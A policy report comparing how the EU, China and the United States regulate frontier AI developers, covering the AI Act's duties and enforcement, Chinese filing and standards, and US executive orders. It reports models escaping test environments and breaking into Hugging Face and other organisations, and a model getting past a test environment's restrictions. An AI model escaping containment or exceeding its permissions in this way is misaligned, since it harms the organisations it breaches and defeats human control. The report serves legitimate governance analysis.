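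On 21 November, countries agreed to a two-year mandate for government experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). China's stated position is more favourable to a treaty than America's. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", wording that also allows China to wait.

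Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of countries did this for cluster munitions, banning them in a separate treaty in 2008 after talks under the convention stalled. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. A separate treaty could set a clear standard sooner, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

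## Legal duties on developers: the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to look for dangers, reduce them and be able to show a regulator that they have done so, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Under a licensing system, the state decides whether a product can be released. A drug company, for example, can't sell a new medicine in the EU until regulators have examined the evidence and approved it. The AI Act instead leaves the release decision to the developer, and the European Commission has to step in if it thinks the developer judged badly. Liability applies after harm, when an injured person sues and a court decides who pays. This gives companies a reason to be careful, but a weak one where the damage could exceed what they could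 afford. The EU has separate product-liability rules, which extend to software from 9 December 2026.

### What the developer of a model with systemic risk must do

The first duty is to tell the Commission that the model exists. Under the Act as marked up with the 2026 changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the developer has two weeks from when a model meets the test for high-impact capabilities or the developer learns that it will. Developers plan their training compute in advance, so the notice can fall due before training ends. A developer that claims an exception must persuade the Commission. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, provided it has new reasons.

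Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They might disguise a request for help making a dangerous pathogen as a scene in a novel.

The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. This task is broader than testing what the model can do, because the size of a risk also depends on who will use the model, what safeguards surround it and how bad the results could be.

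The developer must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident is fairly narrow and doesn't cover near misses. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

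Finally, the developer must protect the model and the machines that hold it against attack, since anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. Publishing the weights doesn't release a developer from any of these duties. The Act exempts the developers of some open-source models from paperwork, but not if the models pose systemic risk.

Developers of all general-purpose models have lighter duties. They must document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties and the heavier ones have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

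### Risk tiers and the Code of Practice

Terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art" leave developers unsure what they must do. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks their model might pose.

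For each risk, the developer normally defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do. The tiers must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer then explains which level of risk it will accept and why, and leaves a safety margin because tests can miss things.

Suppose a developer tests its model's ability to hack into 20 simulated company networks. It decides that a model able to break into ten of them unaided would pose an unacceptable risk without strong safeguards, and it sets a safety margin of three. The model at first breaks into four, which is acceptable. After further training it breaks into eight, which is below ten but inside the margin, so the developer must either add safeguards and reassess the risk or hold the model back. If the model is already on sale, the developer may have to restrict or withdraw it.

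The developer chose the 20 networks, the limit of ten and the margin of three. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the Code requires developers to justify such choices but lets them decide how much justification is enough. One of her examples is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes refused dangerous tasks during tests of its abilities. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task. That is a cautious choice, but another developer could count refusals as failures and make its model look safer. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a standard list of the points where such judgements arise, so that it can compare companies. This seems a sensible improvement, and the Office wouldn't need to know in advance which judgements are right.

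OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed the Code, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. In 2025 xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act.

Signing the Code doesn't change what the law requires. The Act presumes compliance only for companies that follow a harmonised European standard, although commentators, including Martino Lena, often say that signatories have this presumption too. Until a standard exists, a signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Signing therefore mainly makes compliance easier to demonstrate. It may also lower a fine, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount.

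### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had the following powers over developers of general-purpose models.

| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The request must state its purpose and a deadline |
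| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access to it | The information supplied is insufficient, or the Office is investigating systemic risk |
| 93 | Request compliance, safeguards, restricted sale, withdrawal or recall | A request for safeguards needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine the developer | The developer acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to reply |

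The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials request access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it, up to the level that the developer's own employees have. Officials can make the developer switch off logging so that it can't watch what they test. They may also appoint outside experts, after checking for business ties to the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

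Article 93 allows the Commission to request compliance with the general duties in Articles 53 and 54, but it doesn't mention the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. To make a developer add safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can still fine a developer for breaching Article 55, and it can ask the developer to withdraw a model where that is "necessary and appropriate".

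In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before completing the full procedure, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage and, on first examination, a breach of the Act. This power is the closest the regime comes to licensing, though a model can go on sale unless the Commission intervenes.

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act limits fines on developers of general-purpose models to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the limit would be €15 million, or 30% of turnover, although the fine must be proportionate. Some press accounts give the limit as 7%, but that figure comes from Article 99 and applies to banned uses of AI, such as social scoring.

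The scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts, can send the Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who specialises in verifying AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser. It has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies with complaints about the developer of a model they build on.

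### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month, sending requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so the date given by the legal site Mondaq, 29 August, can't be right. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post about enforcement that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, published that weekend.

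Virkkunen told TVN24 that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data (*Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The safety questions covered how developers secure their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them and how developers monitor them after release. Virkkunen said the Commission had enclosed guidance on carrying out an external evaluation. The copyright questions went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office.

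Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", but Article 91 of the Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to supply what the Commission asks for. A developer that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine. For some other AI products, answering a simple request is optional under the Act.

The Commission at first refused to name the recipients, saying that these were only requests and that talks were continuing. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among them. Arab48 reported that the Commission was by then reviewing the replies. As far as is publicly known, it had not opened formal proceedings or fined anyone by early December.

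That fits the Office's stated method. Since 2025 it has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which staff go through a developer's safety practices with the company. In an answer on its help site, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes these talks as the "first tool of choice" and expects to hold more of them. It keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Private talks can fix problems quickly, and companies may be franker in them, but outsiders can't tell whether the talks are working.

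### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In July 2025 more than 45 companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act by two years. A spokesman replied that there would be no grace period and no pause, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). But four months later the Commission proposed a delay in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026.

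The Omnibus mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, those with sensitive uses. Duties for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. National Law Review points out that the duties have barely changed.

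The dates did not change for the duties on general-purpose models, the enforcement powers that began in August, or the transparency rules that require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The EU has therefore been slower to protect people from biased hiring software than to supervise frontier models, which is the reverse of what critics of "existential risk" talk might expect. The law also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

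The Omnibus strengthened the AI Office in one respect, by giving it detailed powers over products whose developer also made the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. For these products, officials can inspect premises, interview staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until it cooperates. The rules for models don't let officials inspect premises, so those with questions about a developer's safety practices may find it easier to start with the product.

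### Did the Act cover the July break-in?

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, about three weeks before the Commission could enforce developers' duties, though the duties already applied. The case raised the question of whether they cover testing before release. Press reports called this unclear, but Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

The AI Act's text partly supports both readings. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, but Article 55 requires developers to address risks that stem from development. The two articles are consistent if the duty applies to models that a developer sells or is about to sell. The developer would then have to account for dangers that arose while it was building the model, but pure research on a model that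 will never be released would stay outside the Act.

OpenAI's test involved its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a research prototype it never meant to release. The Act's exclusion covers only activity "prior to" a model's release, so once customers in the EU can use a model, further tests on it fall within the Act. It is much harder to apply the Act to the prototype.

One argument for applying the Act is that the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the models did reach the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside a laboratory to gather data, whereas OpenAI had planned a closed test and lost control of it. A second argument is that internal use can bring a model under the Act. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model with systemic risk counts as being on the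 market once its developer uses it in one of the developer's own systems, even if only internally. That would cover a prototype that writes a company's code every day in the EU, but probably not one that is only being tested.

The third argument is the best for Virkkunen. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats a model's life cycle as beginning with its main pre-training run, and later refinement by the same developer as part of the same model. So if OpenAI had built the prototype on a base model that it already sold, the Act would arguably cover both. On this reading, the Act would not cover a prototype with its own pre-training run. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and no court has ruled on the point.

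Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in depends on how the Act defines a serious incident. The models took some credentials and opened five datasets, but nobody died and no infrastructure suffered irreversible damage. The strongest argument for a duty to report would be that the models had infringed data-protection law, if what they reached included personal data. The legal scholar Herbosch concluded that the Act did require a report. OpenAI's signature on the Code strengthens the case, since the Code commits signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's role. A company that had not signed could dispute that it had to report.

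No EU official could have ordered OpenAI to stop in July, either. Today the Commission could use interim measures to keep Sol off the European market, but its powers mostly concern whether and how a model is sold. They do not expressly allow an official to halt a test or a training run, least of all one in California.

On balance, Virkkunen is right about models that are on sale or being prepared for sale, but the press is right about prototypes. The legal gap is smaller than "testing before release" suggests, but it matters because a developer is likely to try its most dangerous experiments on models that it doesn't intend to sell. Anthropic disclosed in late July that three of its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, which suggests that such accidents are not rare. Closing the gap would take an amendment that tied the duties to a model's training or capabilities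 instead of its sale.

### Speed, staff and cost

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. Developers now release new flagship models every few months. A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, on top of the time needed to investigate. Defenders of the law can reply that developers had to comply from 2025, that the dialogues were changing their practices before any fine was possible, and that interim measures exist for emergencies. This is a fair answer to the charge that the law is useless, but a less convincing defence of its pace, because nobody has yet seen the Commission use its emergency power.

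The staffing problem looks more serious. Press reports put the Office's safety unit at 36 or about 40 people, and the lower figure, from Stan, has the clearer source. With about ten companies facing safety questions, 36 people means fewer than four for each company, and they also have to run evaluations and keep up with the science. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Virkkunen says that advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate and that the work requires a very high level of expertise.

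The Office can borrow expertise from its panel and outside contractors, and it can leave much of the work to companies, because the law makes them responsible for assessment. But it still needs enough staff to catch false reports, and a small unit may struggle to notice what is missing from reports written by much larger safety teams. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the frontier laboratories, which would let officials see more of the laboratories' work but would require even more staff.

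The last complaint is that the rules burden a European AI industry that barely exists. The companies that signed the 2025 letter called the rules unclear and thought they would hold back innovation. This argument is weaker than it sounds for the duties on systemic risk, which fall mainly on American and Chinese developers. A European start-up whose models stay well below the compute threshold will probably never have to meet them. European companies that build on foreign models gain a right to information about those models and a way to file complaints. The duties are more likely to harm Europe indirectly, if foreign developers release models there late or not at all, or if a growing European developer hesitates to exceed the threshold.

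Virkkunen argues more broadly that competition pushes companies to sell products they have not tested enough, and that countries which now reject regulation will soon return to it because they fear serious incidents. She also suspects that some warnings of catastrophe are marketing. But according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she told reporters in October that if a company says its system is very dangerous, it should not put it on the market.

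## State supervision of developers: China

China has no single AI law like the EU's. The government supervises developers through filing, assessment and standards. In filing, a company registers its algorithm or service with the state. In an assessment, the company or an outside body tests the service against official criteria, and regulators review the results. Standards set out those criteria in detail. *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on research by Concordia AI, an AI safety group in Beijing and Singapore, describes a layered system, from binding rules on particular kinds of AI to voluntary standards.

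Chinese ministries can write a rule for a new product within months, without waiting for the legislature. China's system is also closer to licensing than the EU's AI Act, because the developer of a public chatbot needs the regulator's acceptance before launch, whereas the Act leaves the launch decision to the developer. But a Chinese developer has less to rely on if an official refuses, because the criteria are scattered across many documents and some are formally optional. Standards coded GB are mandatory and those coded GB/T are only recommended, but a company would be unwise to ignore a recommended standard that officials use to judge its filing.

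### What a developer must do before launching a chatbot

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on the four sets of rules that matter most, and the police and the industry ministry share some of the enforcement.

| Rules | In force since | Who issued them | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation provisions | March 2022 | CAC, industry ministry, police ministry, market regulator | File algorithms that could influence public opinion |
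| Deep synthesis provisions | January 2023 | CAC, industry ministry, police ministry | The same for software that generates text, images, voices or video |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | CAC and six other bodies | Security assessment; duties on training data and content |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | CAC, industry ministry, police ministry, broadcasting regulator | Visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content |

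The Interim Measures require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this broadly, so a general-purpose chatbot open to everyone normally needs both.

The company must first ensure that its training data comes from lawful sources and respects intellectual property, and that it has a legal basis for using personal information. The standards committee TC260 set numerical thresholds for checking the data in a 2024 technical document, which it later developed into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. Under the 2024 text, a company should reject any source in which more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. Staff should then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole collection, and at least 96% of them should be acceptable.

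Next the company tests what the chatbot says. The 2025 standard lists 31 risks in five categories, and violation of core socialist values comes first, according to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter. The others are discrimination, unfair commercial practices, breaches of individual rights and unreliable service. The 2024 document called for a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering these risks. The company asks the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of another set that it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by blocking every mention of politics.

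The company then sends its assessment to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling data. Provincial officials test the model themselves before the national CAC makes the final decision. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services under this process. A company that builds on an already registered model goes through a lighter procedure. The algorithm filing is a separate online registration that describes what the algorithm does and how the company judged its safety.

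Once the chatbot is running, the company must put visible notices on some of its output and embed hidden data that identifies the provider. If the model produces illegal content, the company must stop the output, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities, who can suspend the service. China keeps issuing more specific rules, including the ban on AI partners for minors covered in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

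Companies take the approval requirement seriously. In 2023 they held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished the Interim Measures, then released several major products once the rules took effect in August, according to Outlook India.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

Since finishing the Interim Measures, the CAC has issued few new binding rules on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator has kept its influence through TC260's annual framework instead. TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists a cyberspace research academy and the CAC's own data and technology centre among the drafters, alongside other specialist bodies, research institutes and companies. The South Korean news site OhmyNews counts 26 organisations. Alibaba and Huawei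 contributed to the previous version, so large developers help write the document that regulators may later use to assess them.

The non-binding framework pairs each kind of risk with technical countermeasures, then gives separate advice to model developers, deployers, operators and users. It also covers matters that a Western safety document would probably leave out, such as other countries' export controls, which TC260 classes as an inherent safety risk of AI because they can cut off the supply of chips and software.

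An annex sets out five levels of risk, based on the setting, the system's intelligence and the scale of use. A film-recommendation bot with a few thousand users would presumably rank near the bottom, and an agent that can switch off part of a power grid near the top. TC260 leaves the details to each industry's regulators. A frontier model therefore has no grade of its own until someone decides what to use it for, which is almost the opposite of the EU's approach to systemic risk.

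The annex on agents treats them rather like employees, as OhmyNews points out. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. A person must approve high-risk actions. When the organisation retires an agent, it cancels the agent's credentials and shuts down any remaining processes. These are sensible precautions against ordinary accidents, but most of them depend on the agent being unable to get round its permissions.

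Earlier versions of the framework contributed to more formal rules quite quickly. According to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, TC260 published the first framework in September 2024 and a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it four months later. Standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force within another nine months. TC260 published the second framework in September 2025 and ten days later invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk grading. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding requirements much faster than the United States does.

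The framework was probably only partly responsible for these rules and standards. The CAC published its draft labelling rules within days of the first framework, and the drafts behind GB/T 45654-2025 were older. The framework seems to combine a plan for new standards with a list of work already under way.

### Agents and the missing AI law

In early 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The national computer emergency centre warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete a user's emails or a company's production data. AI Safety in China expected the episode to speed up existing work on agent standards.

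On 8 May the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which includes a translation, highlights the passage on which decisions agents may make. Developers are to separate decisions that only the user may make, decisions an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions it may make alone. The user keeps the right to know what the agent is doing and to overrule it. For example, a shopping agent might compare prices by itself but ask before it pays.

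The policy also divides agents by where people use them. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the sector's regulator will decide which uses to allow and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the government will rely mainly on companies' self-assessments and on the platforms that distribute agents.

The legal commentary on Mondaq describes the text as a policy document that shows where regulators are heading, although press reports sometimes describe its provisions as rules that developers must follow. Much of the text supports the commentary's reading, since it consists of instructions for officials to "explore" and "study" things.

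China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, believes it would be the first in the world. TC260 has separately proposed eight agent standards and wants to finish six of them within a year or two. They cover subjects such as security testing and how agents work together. According to AI Safety in China, TC260's report concentrates on data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one agent to another, but also proposes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

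China still has no general AI law. Lawmakers added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but it created no new legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China. Scholars have written complete draft laws, and some were still circulating in October 2026. Writing in *Science*, a group that included staff of DeepSeek and Alibaba praised the existing system as friendly to innovation but asked for one consolidated law to make it clearer. The government appears to prefer adding rules as it needs them.

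### Political content and catastrophic danger

The specialists who have read the texts most closely largely agree that this system mainly addresses risks other than catastrophe. Sheehan and Singer conclude that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) finds that current measures mostly address harmful content and security problems, and that preparation for catastrophic risk remains underdeveloped.

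In general, the more binding a Chinese text is, the less it covers catastrophic risk. To pass the assessment under the Interim Measures, a developer must show that its model upholds core socialist values, treats people fairly, respects their rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable. None of the five categories in GB/T 45654-2025 covers weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. TC260's advisory emergency guidelines of September 2025 sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity but mention frontier risks only briefly. The framework, which is voluntary, has the fullest coverage of the dangers that worry Western safety researchers.

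The official concern may still be sincere. In February 2025 the government's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese regulation often moves from guidance to standards to enforcement, so subjects now covered by guidance may later be covered by requirements. The mandatory agent standard will be a good test of this. If the final text requires developers to prove that they can contain and shut down an agent, China's binding rules will address catastrophic danger for the first time.

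The tests China built for censorship could also be used to check for other risks. A regulator that already requires 1,000 test questions and a minimum pass rate could add questions about making nerve agents without changing the procedure. Zhang and colleagues see the numerical thresholds as evidence that Chinese officials are willing to set firm technical limits. The method would work less well for loss of control, because a question-and-answer test reveals little about what an agent will do over several days with network access.

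Some Chinese experts think Western fears are exaggerated. Geopolitechs reports a common view that runaway-agent scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, whereas people can impose computing quotas, spending limits and shutdown controls. The July break-in counts against this view, since OpenAI had also restricted its models to an isolated environment and they got out. Lianhe Zaobao reported that Zhang Hongjiang, a computer scientist and visiting professor at Tsinghua University, told a forum the episode was "quite shocking" because the models had gone beyond the limits people set for them.

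### What Chinese developers test and publish

China has few binding rules on catastrophic risk, so much depends on what companies do voluntarily. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including by trying to make them misbehave. An updated version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". Five new companies signed it, but DeepSeek did not, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

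Chinese developers have published little about how they test for risk. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote. Five of the 17 other signatories had also failed to, so the problem was not limited to Chinese companies. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication but has not released the results. Companies may well do more than they publish, but outsiders cannot assess unpublished work.

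The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote the most detailed Chinese safety framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines", where a developer should add protections and oversight, and "red lines", where the developer may have to stop development or release. The lines cover hacking, biological threats and loss of control. The laboratory offers the framework as a voluntary model for companies.

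The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, also tests developers' models. In 2025 it examined 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series and rated two as high risk. One concern was whether amateurs could use the models to produce complete attack code. In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests in June and July and planned to issue certificates and publish results afterwards, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Entry is voluntary, so companies with the least safe models can opt out.

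Practice may have started to change in the second half of 2026. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reported that Seed, ByteDance's AI research unit, announced an Alignment and Preparedness team in October and began recruiting ten researchers worldwide. The News' *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* adds that Seed promised the team computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams and planned to have universities and other institutions check its work. A Chinese state-backed newspaper described Seed as the country's first frontier laboratory with such a division. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 in September and new curbs in October on using Moonshot AI's model, Kimi, for offensive hacking. Researchers had said in August that Kimi K3 got past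 the restrictions of a UK AISI test environment, which gave Moonshot a reason for caution.

Ten researchers is a small number for a company of ByteDance's size. The promised computing power matters more, if the company provides it, because safety teams can't test large models without it.

### Would the rules have covered the July break-in?

If a Chinese company had run OpenAI's test, with a flagship model already on sale and a prototype it never meant to release, the Interim Measures would almost certainly not have covered the prototype. They exclude companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The flagship's chatbot would have gone through filing and assessment, but a hacking test inside the company is not part of the service that the CAC approved. The EU's text leaves more room to argue that a prototype built on a commercial model is covered.

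China's Cybersecurity Law would also have applied to the intrusion itself. It forbids breaking into other people's networks, whether or not AI is involved, although its drafters had human attackers in mind. Separate rules require network operators to report serious incidents within hours, but that duty applies most clearly to the company whose systems were breached. A developer probably would not have had to report that its own model was the intruder.

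The official guidance now fits the case much better. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Framework 3.0 describes the same sequence and includes advice for the development stage. The May policy makes safety a baseline for agents from research onwards. None of these gives officials clear legal power to halt a test. The mandatory agent standard might, depending on whether it covers agents still in development or only those on the market.

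But Chinese officials probably have more power in practice than the legal texts give them. In 2023 companies waited for the CAC before the Interim Measures were in force, and a company that needs approval for its next product has good reason to obey an informal request. Officials could probably have stopped such a test if they had known about it, but they might well not have known, because China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

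### Objections to the Chinese system, and the case for it

Outsiders can see little of how the system works. The CAC publishes lists of the services it has accepted, but not its assessments or its reasons for turning others down. A foreign researcher can't tell whether a filed model barely passed, or whether the reviewers asked about anything more dangerous than banned political speech. The system also enforces censorship. When a chatbot declines to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests, the system is working as intended, and people who object to that will reasonably hesitate to call the same process a safety check.

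Independent checking is also weak. Li Yangchun, of the academy that helped draft Framework 3.0, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. But the best-known outside tester, CAICT, belongs to a ministry that also promotes the industry. The legal scholar Angela Zhang has argued that the Chinese government's roles as policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator conflict. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre acknowledged that China still needed routine professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and, most relevant to frontier safety, the strength of models' safeguards.

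Filing is also poorly suited to open-weight models, which many Chinese developers publish, because it regulates services offered to the Chinese public. If a company posts a model's weights online and someone in another country removes the safeguards, the CAC's approval of the company's own chatbot does not restrict how the modified model is used.

The defenders' best point is that China acted early and made its rules binding. Its requirements for generative AI took effect a year before the EU's AI Act became law, and companies followed them. Chinese experts quoted in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* ask why the United States presents itself as the leader on AI safety when it lacks even a basic federal framework. That is a fair challenge, but China has binding rules on chatbots and very few on catastrophic risk.

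The speed of revision is a more distinctive strength. Wen Yuheng, the law professor who called the framework a ruler for regulators, told 央视新闻 that three versions in three years reflected a policy of small, quick steps. TC260 added escapes from test environments to its guidance within two months of the July break-in, while amending the AI Act would take the EU much longer. This comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage, because guidance is easier to change than law in any country.

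Zhang and colleagues propose building on China's existing approval process. Regulators would require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers maintain safety frameworks with set thresholds and planned responses. China would need no new agency, and companies already expect to be tested before launch. The process would still miss a model that its developer never plans to launch, unless regulators also began the tests during development.

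## Voluntary commitments and disclosure laws: the United States

The United States relies mostly on companies' promises and, in a few states, on laws that make companies disclose what they are doing about the largest risks. No federal law gives developers safety duties like those in the EU's AI Act, and, unlike in China, chatbots don't need a regulator's approval before launch.

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company has no legal duty to make. It can go further than any law that could pass, but a company that falls short usually faces only embarrassment. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), for example, companies promised the Biden administration that they would publish their safety-testing procedures and join a forum to develop shared standards.

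A disclosure law requires a company to publish or report certain facts, and the government can punish a company that fails to do so or lies. It doesn't normally set a safety standard. A carmaker under such a law would have to publish its brake tests but could still sell a car with poor brakes. Supporters expect customers, journalists and lawmakers to act on what they learn.

### From the 2023 order to a secret testing framework

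President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and share safety-test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His AI Action Plan that July treated regulation mainly as an obstacle. It told agencies to look for rules that hindered AI and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal money.

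By spring 2026, models could find long-overlooked flaws in critical software, and officials drafted an executive order on testing such models. Trump called off the first signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. That draft would have let officials examine a model for up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted a limit of 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

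Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence. Because the tests concern only hacking, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

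The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme could miss dangers if a major developer declines to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short.

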